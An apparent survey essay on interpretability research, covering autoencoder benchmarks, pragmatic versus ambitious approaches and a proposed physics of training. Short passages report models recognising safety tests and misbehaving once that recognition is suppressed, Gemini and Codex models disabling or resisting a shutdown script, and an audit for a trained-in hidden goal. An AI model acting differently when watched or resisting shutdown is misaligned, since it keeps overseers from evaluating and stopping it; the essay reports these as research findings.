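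Such a paper is hard to publish elsewhere because its scope is so narrow. BlackboxNLP also ran a Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants took a recent paper and followed one or more of four themes:

- strengthening its baselines, for instance by tuning them properly
- removing parts of its method to see which ones produce the result
- trying the method on other models, tasks or software
- measuring the outcome differently, for example with human judges.

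The first two closely resemble habits that Sculley and colleagues recommended for machine learning in general in 2018. The organisers welcomed negative results, but wrote that the challenge was meant to enrich earlier work and not to question its validity. This is a tactful way to recruit people who may have to criticise colleagues. But enriching earlier work can't always be separated from questioning its validity, since a result that disappears under a fair baseline was not valid.

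The workshop is due to meet in Budapest on 28 October 2026. A special track can publish good reproductions without affecting ordinary papers, where the problem arises. If the track works as intended, more papers in the workshop's main programme should include random baselines in later years.

### Beyond a single trained network

Barez and colleagues describe the standards of interpretability as still evolving, and cite several recent papers that call for higher ones. One of these, the ICML position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), argues that a science of AI must study how training produces a behaviour. The title refers to film crews leaving mistakes to be corrected after shooting. Biderman, Khan and colleagues think AI developers do the same when they adjust a finished model without asking why it went wrong.

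Biderman and colleagues object that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single moment in its training. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small usually does not know whether it exists in a larger version, in a copy trained from a different random start, or halfway through training. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across model sizes and stages of training, and found that the general mechanisms were consistent but the components that carried them out changed considerably. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron describes a chance result of one training run, and that a theory should describe what stays the same.

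This is a good standard for the universality claim in *Zoom In*, which is about networks in general. It is less suited to other purposes, such as repairing one deployed model, which requires knowing about that model's neurons, including their accidental features. Biderman and colleagues accept that explanations of a single model have uses, for example in checking a product, but consider them scientifically limited.

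Studying training also makes a stronger kind of experiment possible. Angelica Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop internal representations of syntax, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. They then changed when the representations developed during training and confirmed that the representations helped cause the jump. Ablating them in the finished model could have shown only that the ability depends on them, not that they led to it.

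Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress, from easiest to hardest: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a desired property. They do not treat any of these as proof of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good procedure by trying thousands, without knowing why it worked.

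Their example of good practice is a study of memorisation. Before running any experiments, the researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. The first results showed no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. A follower of Popper might be uneasy about keeping a hypothesis after it failed its first test. The best defence is that the prediction stayed the same while the measurements improved, and the later studies could also have contradicted it.

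The current calls for higher standards are less independent than one would assume from the number of papers. Barez and Saphra both helped write this position paper, and Biderman and Saphra helped write Barez's survey. Barez also helped organise the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and write a proposal to change how the field reviews its work.

### Reviewing after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) motivates that proposal with a failure of ordinary peer review. Two reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, explained how small networks learn group operations, a family that includes modular addition, and reached contradictory conclusions. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made direct comparison impossible. Each paper's reviewers had judged it on its own and were not responsible for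 reconciling it with the other.

Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where reviewing continues after publication, as a complement to conference review. Researchers already post failed replications, small corrections and doubts about methods, but these are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers cannot find them. The platform would collect them beside the claims they concern, together with code and partial results that others could build on.

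Guidelines would come from these discussions. If several replications found that a certain test exposed false circuits, someone could propose the test as a guideline. Others could argue against it with evidence, and the page would stay open to revision. Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as MIAME, a 2001 standard for what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes. MIAME is a modest precedent, because people can agree on what to report before they agree on how to interpret it. Lan and colleagues also want minimal requirements, and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

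The most ambitious part of the plan would record what each claim depends on, down to individual experiments and plots. If a later study undermined any of these, the system would lower the claim's estimated probability and alert the people following it. For example, if a claim about a circuit depends on three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, the claim has a probability of about 0.73. If a replication lowers the probability of one assumption to 0.2, the claim's probability falls to about 0.16.

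The arithmetic is easy, but researchers have no agreed way to estimate a probability such as 0.9 for an assumption like "patching does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused". Lan and colleagues would use AI agents to trace the dependencies and have people check them, and they present the resulting numbers only as suggestions. A list of dependencies would be useful even without probabilities. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, and a platform like this could show which published claims share an assumption that has failed.

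Lan and colleagues answer the objection that practical success is enough by asking how anyone would measure it. Even a practical test needs a standard, because a method for steering a model may do well on a benchmark that leaves out the cases that matter in use. They also answer the objection that rules discourage creativity, replying that the community should drop any rule it can't justify with evidence.

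It is less clear who would do the work, since checking other people's results takes time and brings little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would help, much as programmers show employers their code, but a portfolio helps a career only if employers value it. They take the lively discussions on LessWrong as a sign that people will take part, but a new platform would have to persuade people to leave a site they already use or to post everything twice. The platform had no user community when they published the proposal, and they planned to test interest with surveys and workshops.

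## Sparse autoencoders and the split between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Lan and colleagues asked how anyone would measure the practical success of an interpretability method. In 2025 several teams tried to measure it for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few units from a large dictionary. Simpler methods did better on most of the tasks the teams chose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and began to judge its work by such tasks, while other researchers argued that the field should keep trying to understand networks in full.

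### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Much of the early enthusiasm came from examples that were easy to interpret. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and found one autoencoder unit that was active almost only on Arabic script and another that was active almost only on DNA sequences. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations.

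One of these units responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering with a unit in this way replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's current value, $\alpha$ the value the researcher chooses and $d_j$ the unit's direction in the dictionary. If the unit stands at 2 and the researcher sets it to 50, the model receives 48 extra copies of the direction. The rest of $h$ stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Steering can therefore work well with a dictionary that misses much of what the model represents.

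Successful steering also doesn't show that researchers needed an autoencoder to find the direction. They could have looked for a bridge direction by comparing the model's activations on texts that mention the bridge with its activations on other texts.

### Five hundred concepts and a simple subtraction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using two layers of each and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from labels that an automated pipeline had given to units in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, so each concept had a unit that supposedly represented it. Most of the rival methods learned from 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

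The simplest of these rivals is the difference in means,

$$w=\text{average}(h\mid\text{concept present})-\text{average}(h\mid\text{concept absent})$$

If activations average $(4,1)$ in texts about the bridge and $(1,1)$ in other texts, the difference gives the direction $w = (3,0)$. A researcher can detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation lies along $w$, or steer the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations.

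The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

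Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero, as when a fluent answer about the bridge ignores the question.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
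| Difference in means | Subtracts two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen by its label | Uses the unit that supposedly represents the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen with the 144 texts | Uses the unit that best separates them | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns to classify activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words | 0.914 | – |

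Using labelled texts to choose the unit raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of their deficit came from poor labels. But counting words did almost as well, which means these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. A high detection score here is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, and choosing better units for detection did not improve steering at all. A direction that separates two sets of texts is not necessarily one that the model uses to produce text.

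Wu and colleagues accept that the autoencoders' poor results are partly due to the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. In the smaller Gemma, the autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the base model but used to steer the version trained to follow instructions.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would improve steering too. They used posts that their writers had tagged by topic, from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to law. A unit matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

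On several forums, these units steered the larger Gemma about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. When the pair instead used 100 random units with their original labels, the scores were close to the earlier, low ones. Their selection had included a filter for units that directly affect the model's output, but removing it made only a modest difference. Most units that were active on a topic also made the model write about it.

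The comparison with LoRA is less favourable than it looks, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also picked the most promising units, whereas the benchmark had sampled concepts from the whole list. Their result shows that some units steer well and that labelled data can identify them. But a researcher with labelled data can also subtract two averages, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not try on their own topics.

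They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and therefore unattractive in a product. They consider it useful in research, where changing a unit and watching the output tests the unit's label better than looking at the texts that activate it.

### Unfamiliar prompts and larger dictionaries

Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. In March 2025 it reported that, in a test on harmful requests, a classifier that used only a few readable units did worse than an ordinary probe on prompts unlike its training data. The team had expected it to do better on such prompts because it would rely less on accidental patterns. The team also got poor results trying to make models forget particular knowledge. One partial exception comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders helped to detect personal information, but not when all the text was in English.

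The team concluded that reconstruction error at a given sparsity was the wrong thing to measure. It had spent most of the year trying to reduce that error without knowing how small it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

Another problem is whether an autoencoder's units are the model's own basic features, as many researchers had hoped. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this by moving units from a large autoencoder into a smaller one, a technique they called stitching. Some units could replace similar ones already in the smaller autoencoder. Adding others improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. Nothing suggests that the larger autoencoder is complete either.

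The team then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A unit for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a small dictionary may miss concepts, while a large one may use a single unit for a combination of simpler concepts. The list of features therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses as well as on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, which found that autoencoders learn different features even from the same data.

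### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All the benchmark's tasks start with a concept that the researcher can already name. Wu and colleagues point out that their best methods need such a concept and autoencoders do not. Researchers cannot collect labelled examples of a concept they have not thought of, but an autoencoder gives them a list of candidates to read through. An incomplete dictionary can still be valuable for finding new concepts, because one surprising unit may be enough to start an investigation. Google DeepMind's team kept this use of autoencoders when it cut back its work on them. One of its examples was the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

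Samuel Marks and colleagues devised a test closer to this use. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. Barez and colleagues note that the teams used different techniques, which made it possible to compare the techniques. But the teams could also search a collection of training documents, a few of which were plainly suspicious. Finding these took little more than a good search engine. If a model developed a hidden goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

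Barez and colleagues also describe a success with known concepts, using a method called PISCES. It uses an autoencoder to find the units for a topic such as biological toxins, then rewrites the model weights that activate those units so that they push against the topic. The model's accuracy on the topic fell almost to chance, its general abilities survived, and it lost less unrelated knowledge than with rival methods. Google DeepMind's poor results in making models forget therefore don't rule out every use of autoencoders for that purpose.

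### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering. They wanted researchers to begin with a long-term safety goal and then choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident of reaching the goal.

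Their main example came from Anthropic. The long-term goal was to keep safety tests informative for models that might behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its usual tests, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. The proxy task was to suppress this recognition and repeat the tests. Researchers found a direction in the activations that represented the recognition and subtracted that direction while the model ran. Claude then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Autoencoders did no better at this than ordinary steering, although researchers had hoped for years that they would find cleaner directions.

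Barez and colleagues observe that the same example does not fully explain how Claude recognises a test. If the direction contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it might also have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubted this had happened but thought researchers should check for it.

The team also recommended trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Without needing to examine activations, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and Gemini complied every time. But the explanation may not cover other models, because Palisade, a research organisation, later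 found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Researchers may still explore out of curiosity under this approach, but only for a limited time. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, then checks whether the findings can improve performance on some task or predict the result of a new experiment. If not, the team usually moves on. It accepts that this could end research that would have become useful later, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work to protect.

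### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often finds that several assumptions were wrong at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

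His evidence comes from small transformers that he and his colleagues trained on Python code in 2025, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit in such a network connects to only a few others, so the circuits are easier to trace. One circuit closes quotations, which in Python can use single or double marks. An early layer has one unit that responds to any quotation mark and another that is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model predicts the matching mark.

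In the team's comparison, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss. Gao also compares them with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and the account of it leaves out the MLP layers. The sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a somewhat harder test, where the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text, not just over similar sentences.

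The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules out building a leading commercial model this way. Gao hopes instead for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a version might reveal patterns that recur in larger models.

Gao acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with GPT-2. His team built new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. A tidy circuit in a sparse model may differ from the one an ordinary model uses for the same task, much as the compiled and compressed sorting networks represented positions differently. Gao thinks researchers could link the two kinds of model for a narrow range of inputs, but they still need to show this for large models.

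### Winning without an explanation

A method can score highest on a proxy task without explaining anything. In *AxBench*, prompting ranked first for steering, and it works by telling the model what to write. An engineer who only wants to control a model should use the prompt, but the lack of explanation is a problem when researchers treat a higher score as evidence that they understand the model better.

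The pragmatic approach could also discourage explanation indirectly. Looking inside a model takes time and special tools. If researchers who do this extra work have to beat methods that skip it, the projects that survive may be those that happen to raise a score, even if others taught people more about the model. A team could track both, but it is much easier to report that a rate of deception fell by ten points than to say how much anyone learned.

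How serious this is depends on the task. In the hidden-goal exercise, people have to find something out about a model, so prompting and steering help only if they lead to the right answer. Nanda's team also accepts successful prediction as a proxy task, such as correctly predicting the effect of changing one part of a model. An explanation of the quotation circuit could pass such a test without making the model any more useful.

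Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a related standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. A finding should lead someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade a paper on how precisely it describes the action and how well it tests whether the action works. They rate the indirect-object paper low on both, and methods that edit facts in a model high on both. Even at the 2025 workshop on the subject, for 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer thought the work did not do enough to support action.

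Their criteria include more than practical gain. An intervention should leave unrelated behaviour intact, the finding should carry over to other models, and authors should compare their method with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with other interpretability methods. Prompting might perform best in the last comparison, but it would not identify the components that the other criteria concern.

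Orgad and colleagues also mention a case that supports curiosity-driven research. Work on induction heads, which began with very small transformers, influenced the design of Mamba, a later kind of language model that works without attention. Nobody studying a two-layer transformer in 2021 could easily have named designing such a model as a proxy task. But such successes are easy to list afterwards, and they don't show how many similar projects led nowhere. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, though they don't ask all research to be useful immediately.

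### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six orientations, each with its own measure of success, so the pragmatic and ambitious approaches are not the only choices.

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without a complete account | Results on proxy tasks | Short-term |
| Ambitious | Give a complete causal account | Faithful explanations that predict activations | Long-term |
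| Developmental | Describe how abilities form during training | Signs of a transition that match the formation of a mechanism | Long-term |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium-term |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and internal evidence | Medium-term |
| Automated | Use AI to analyse models at scale | Coverage and faithfulness | Short-term |

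These programmes can overlap. A probe that gives early warning of a problem during training is both pragmatic and part of the study of models across time. Barez and colleagues find the sparse transformers hard to classify because these models serve an ambitious aim through a practical change in design. They suggest that such work may become its own engineering programme.

They also rate how well each orientation would hold up against a model that tries to deceive its examiners. Ambitious interpretability gets "high", pragmatic "medium", and the introspective and automated kinds "low", though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Ambitious research has so far produced most of its results in small, controlled settings, so its rating describes how well a complete account would hold up if someone had one.

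The rating reflects a real difference between the two approaches. A proxy task can reveal that a model misbehaves, as the experiment on Claude did, but passing one cannot rule out other problems. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the ambitious approach to anyone who mainly wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour.

### Recognising a complete account

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can write an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, then substitute the predictions for the real activations and check whether the model still works. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods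 improve. He wants the field to give more credit for passing hard tests, because a rigorous result can look no more impressive than a less rigorous one.

These tasks are also measurable, so the two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. They disagree about which tasks are worth the effort and how long to wait for results. Nanda's team is wary of evidence from models as small as GPT-2, whose quirks may not appear in current systems. Gao thinks researchers can learn to be rigorous by studying small models. His tests are not conclusive either, since a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing.

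A reader who replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that complete understanding was possible, because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up the relevant part for each question would not be enough, since the answer might depend on hidden structure elsewhere in the model, and ruling that out would mean checking everything. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic if researchers settle for a good but incomplete argument. The reader still wanted such research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to new kinds of AI.

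Researchers could test this objection on small sparse models. One team could train such a model to close quotations with the wrong mark after a rare phrase and the correct mark otherwise. A second team, unaware of the exception, would write what it considered a complete account of the circuit. If the account revealed the exception, that would be good evidence that complete explanations can rule out hidden behaviour, at least in small models. If the team missed it and its account still passed the usual tests, those tests would be too weak to support a guarantee.

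## Learning mechanics: the proposal of a physics of training

Researchers in both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability mostly study trained networks. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued for a mathematical theory of training itself, which they call learning mechanics. They compare training to mechanics in physics, with gradients as the forces that move the network's parameters. They claim that such a theory is already emerging and will predict aggregate quantities such as the test loss, not the value of each weight.

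### Five lines of evidence

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Comparison in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear operations | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Networks of infinite width | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws that come from measurement | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
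| Hyperparameters whose effects theorists can separate | Rules for matching the learning rate to the width | The Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Different architectures that generate the same image | Different materials that behave alike at a phase transition |

Theorists can solve the equations of training for networks without nonlinear operations if the weights start in a suitable arrangement. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and the time to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

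Very wide networks can train in two different ways, called lazy and rich. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a single number, the factor multiplying the network's output, determined whether the network formed new representations. The network had 200 units and learned to imitate a "teacher" network of three. When the factor was 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the teacher's three directions. When it was 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. The first case is rich training and the second is lazy training, which the older proofs about very wide networks describe.

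Work on hyperparameters has produced the most practical result. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size. A method called µP rescales the initial weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The supporting theory describes what happens as the width approaches infinity, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

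In one example of shared behaviour, two image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more alike as the models improve. But Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### Seven requirements

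Simon and colleagues list what they want from a finished theory:

- fundamental: it starts from the training procedure, and eventually derives any assumption it makes about the weights
- mathematical: it gives quantities, such as the value at which a curvature will settle
- predictive: simple, repeatable experiments confirm it
- comprehensive: one account covers training, internal representations and final weights, though not in every detail
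- intuitive: it makes deep learning less mysterious to the people who learn it
- useful: it reduces the tuning of hyperparameters, helps people design datasets and supports safety work
- humble: it states where it stops applying.

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions about typical cases to proofs that hold in the worst case. A guarantee that covers every dataset has to cover random labels, from which no network can generalise, so it is little help in predicting how well a network will generalise on real photographs. Physicists make the same choice. The laws of motion allow all the air in a room to gather in one corner, so a worst-case guarantee about pressure would be useless, but the ideal gas law predicts the typical pressure very well.

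A drawback of this preference is that a theory could predict a model's average error to three decimal places without ruling out that one input in a million makes the model do something dangerous.

### Steps that are too large for the curve

The edge of stability is the best example of the kind of law Simon and colleagues have in mind. It begins with a simple calculation. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, a bowl with curvature $a$ and its minimum at zero. The gradient is $a\theta$, so gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

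$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta a\,\theta_t=(1-\eta a)\,\theta_t, \qquad \theta_t=(1-\eta a)^t\,\theta_0$$

The parameter approaches zero only if $1-\eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, so $a$ must be below $2/\eta$. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the previous step did.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.09, the curvature limit is 22.2. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8, so about 11% of it is left after ten steps. With a learning rate of 0.11, the limit falls to 18.2 and the multiplier is −1.2. After ten steps, the parameter is about six times as far from the minimum in the steep direction as at the start, although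 it still converges in the shallow direction.

Cohen and colleagues then measured the curvature of real networks in their steepest direction, $\lambda_{\max}$. They call this curvature sharpness but do not claim that it predicts generalisation. They used the whole training set at every step, not small batches. In one experiment, a small network learned 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

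Classical theory does not predict what happens next. In the experiment, the loss started falling again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. In another run, the team cut the learning rate after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness began to climb at once and stopped near the new limit, which is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness.

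The same thing happened in other architectures. A learning rate small enough to avoid the limit makes training very slow. In a VGG network trained with vanishingly small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have to be below about 0.0009. The team also tested momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. For the common version of momentum, the calculation on a quadratic loss gives a limit of $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, which is 380 for a learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta=0.9$. In networks trained with momentum, the sharpness settled at the limits the formula predicted.

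### Why the sharpness stops rising

Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training does not diverge, and a loss with two parameters, $\tfrac12 yx^2$, illustrates the idea. The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$, and the gradient for $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2$, so large swings in $x$ push $y$ down. If training starts at $x=20$ and $y=210$ with a learning rate of 0.01, $y$ is just over the limit of 200. The swings in $x$ grow to about 26 over the next four steps, but $y$ falls to 199.6, and the swings then begin to shrink. In a real network, training keeps pushing the curvature up again, so it hovers near the limit.

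*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved, for a large region of starting points, why the sharpness ends close to $2/\eta$. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and three colleagues, 2024) averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation accurately predicted the long-term course of training in real networks, but solving it takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. It is also less accurate at high learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU units, the standard kind that set negative numbers to zero.

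This law is impressive by the seven requirements, but it is not yet fundamental. Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising near $2/\eta$, but they can prove that it should rise at all only for simplified networks. The law also needs changing for ordinary training, which uses small batches, because the sharpness then does not settle at any fixed value. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that a related quantity, computed from the batches, settles at $2/\eta$ instead.

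### Fitting a scaling law and deriving one

In its simplest form, a scaling law for the loss of a network with $N$ parameters is

$$L(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters have losses of 4, 3.2 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.8, so $\alpha$ is about 0.097, and a model with a billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.05. Biderman and colleagues report that AI laboratories use such forecasts to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

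Someone can make this forecast without knowing why the loss falls by a fifth each time or when that pattern will end. It must end eventually, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word with certainty. To derive the law, a theorist would have to calculate $\alpha$ from the data and the training procedure before fitting anything to the losses.

A toy version of one proposed explanation shows what a derivation could look like. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the $k$th most common skill matters in proportion to $k^{-1.5}$. If a network learns the $n$ most common skills, the loss that remains is proportional to

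$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-1.5}\approx 2\,n^{-0.5}$$

If $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a network four times as large has half the remaining loss. A researcher could measure how common the skills are, use that to predict the exponent, and then train the networks to check it. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation, whereas a fitted curve's exponent is chosen to match the data.

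Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. Researchers have proposed rival explanations based on the dimension of the data, superposition or the structure of tasks, and the architecture and optimiser may matter too. Simon and colleagues think the regularity of the measurements suggests that a simple explanation exists. That is a reasonable hope, but scaling laws are currently better evidence that training is predictable than that anyone has a theory of it.

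### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They liken the three fields to Marr's three levels of explanation. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests, a behavioural researcher would measure when it refuses, an interpretability researcher would look for the components responsible, and a theorist of learning would ask under what conditions training produces such components.

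A theory of training might help interpretability researchers by showing when their working assumptions hold. They often assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy a few identifiable components, that each is active on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Interpretability research could also help theorists. It uncovered induction heads and the Fourier method for modular addition, which theorists have since studied mathematically. Interpretability researchers also pay closer attention to the structure of data, which theorists have usually simplified.

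The comparison is less developed for psychology. Simon and colleagues place it furthest from learning mechanics, with interpretability in between, and give no example of a result that links all three. They also accept that equations are poorly suited to describing meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. A reader of *Quick Paper Review*, a critical forum post about the proposal, asked whether anyone expects a theory of biology or a formal theory of psychology. If not, the analogy may imply that training will have a good theory while the fields compared to biology and psychology stay largely descriptive.

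### Explanation by training history

Biologists have a general theory, evolution, and Naomi Saphra has long argued that interpretability needs something like it. "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," she says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, adapting a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, she recalls that Europeans once saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a gracious host, while anyone who knows how cuckoos evolved sees that the bird has been tricked.

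A network may likewise contain vestigial parts, like the human tailbone. Language models at first predict words mainly from their immediate neighbours and pick up longer patterns later. A component formed in the early stage could keep an interpretable pattern after the model stops relying on it. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

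In her own work, for example, her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found clusters of them that generalised differently. Each run might have become trapped in its own basin of the loss, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. It was impossible to tell which from the final networks alone. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it during training, although some others moved to the better cluster.

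Saphra accepts that causal claims still need interventions and that some simple claims need no training history. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she admits that she had not spelled out how studying only finished models leads researchers astray. There is evidence that studying only finished models often does not mislead them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) found that a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably during training while its algorithm stayed the same. History may be essential for explaining why a mechanism exists but less often needed for describing what it does.

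Historical explanations can also make risky predictions. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later. For networks, Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's own earlier checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

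### Developmental interpretability

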